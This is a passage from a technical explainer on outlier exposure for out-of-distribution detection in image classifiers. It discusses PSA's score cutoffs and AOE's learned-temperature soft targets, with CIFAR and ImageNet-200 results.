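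PSA's results at different score cutoffs also suggest that outliers near the ID-OOD boundary are useful, though a higher cutoff brings in more outliers overall. When PSA used only outliers that scored below every labelled image, FPR95 was 49.1%. Raising the cutoff to the 10th percentile, which admitted outliers whose scores overlap with those of the lowest-scoring ID images, reduced it to 13.7%. Between the 10th and 50th percentiles, FPR95 stayed between 13.1% and 15.5% with no clear trend.

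### Softer targets for outliers that resemble a class

A uniform target may also be wrong for a genuine outlier, as in Wan and colleagues' example of a school bus that looks like a truck. Their method, AOE, divides the network's logits for the outlier by a temperature $T$ and uses the result as the target:

$$q_T = \mathrm{softmax}\big(f(x')/T\big)$$

If the bus has logits of 0 for "cat" and "dog" and 3 for "truck", its "truck" probability is 0.91. The uniform target is 0.33, so the slope on the "truck" logit is 0.58. With $T = 2$, the target is 0.69 and the slope is 0.22, so each step does less to weaken the features that buses share with trucks. Repeated steps still keep flattening the output, because the target is flatter than the output whenever $T$ is above 1.

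The network learns $T$ during training. One loss term pushes the softened target towards a uniform one, and another pulls the network's output towards the softened target. In Wan and colleagues' runs, $T$ settled between 1.5 and 2 and then gradually fell.

Learning $T$ together with the network's weights raised accuracy slightly over ordinary outlier exposure, from 94.63% to 94.79% on CIFAR-10, from 76.84% to 76.90% on CIFAR-100 and from 85.78% to 86.49% on ImageNet-200. The gain made up for all the accuracy lost to outlier exposure only on ImageNet-200.

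The paper also tests whether resemblance is what makes the new targets work. The table gives FPR95 and accuracy for different outlier targets.

| Outlier target | CIFAR-10 near-OOD | CIFAR-10 far-OOD | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-100 near-OOD | CIFAR-100 far-OOD | CIFAR-100 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 19.8 | 13.1 | 94.6 | 30.7 | 54.8 | 76.8 |
| One random class | 20.5 | 15.5 | 94.5 | 31.0 | 51.2 | 76.8 |
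| Random probabilities | 19.2 | 14.0 | 94.5 | 30.4 | 50.2 | 77.1 |
| Softened, learned $T$ | 17.4 | 10.6 | 94.8 | 30.1 | 46.1 | 76.9 |

Random targets contain no information about resemblance. If the method draws new ones at each step, they average out to the uniform target, so the first three rows should be nearly the same apart from noise. Yet random probabilities achieved about half of AOE's gain on CIFAR-100's far-OOD images and slightly better accuracy than AOE. The rest of AOE's gain on those images is hard to distinguish from variation between runs. The evidence is stronger on CIFAR-10, where neither kind of random target came close to AOE.

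The network matters too. With a WideResNet instead of a ResNet-18, AOE's far-OOD gain on CIFAR-100 shrank from 8.7 points to 1.3.

If uniform targets do more harm when outliers are close, softened targets should help most with methods that make outliers harder. The CIFAR-100 results fit this prediction: adding AOE lowered near-OOD FPR95 by 0.6 points for ordinary exposure, 3.1 for DAL and 5.6 for DOE. On CIFAR-10, the order was reversed, with reductions of 2.4, 1.6 and 1.4 points. Wan and colleagues don't report accuracy for these combinations, so it is unclear whether softer targets would recover the accuracy that DOE and DAL lose.
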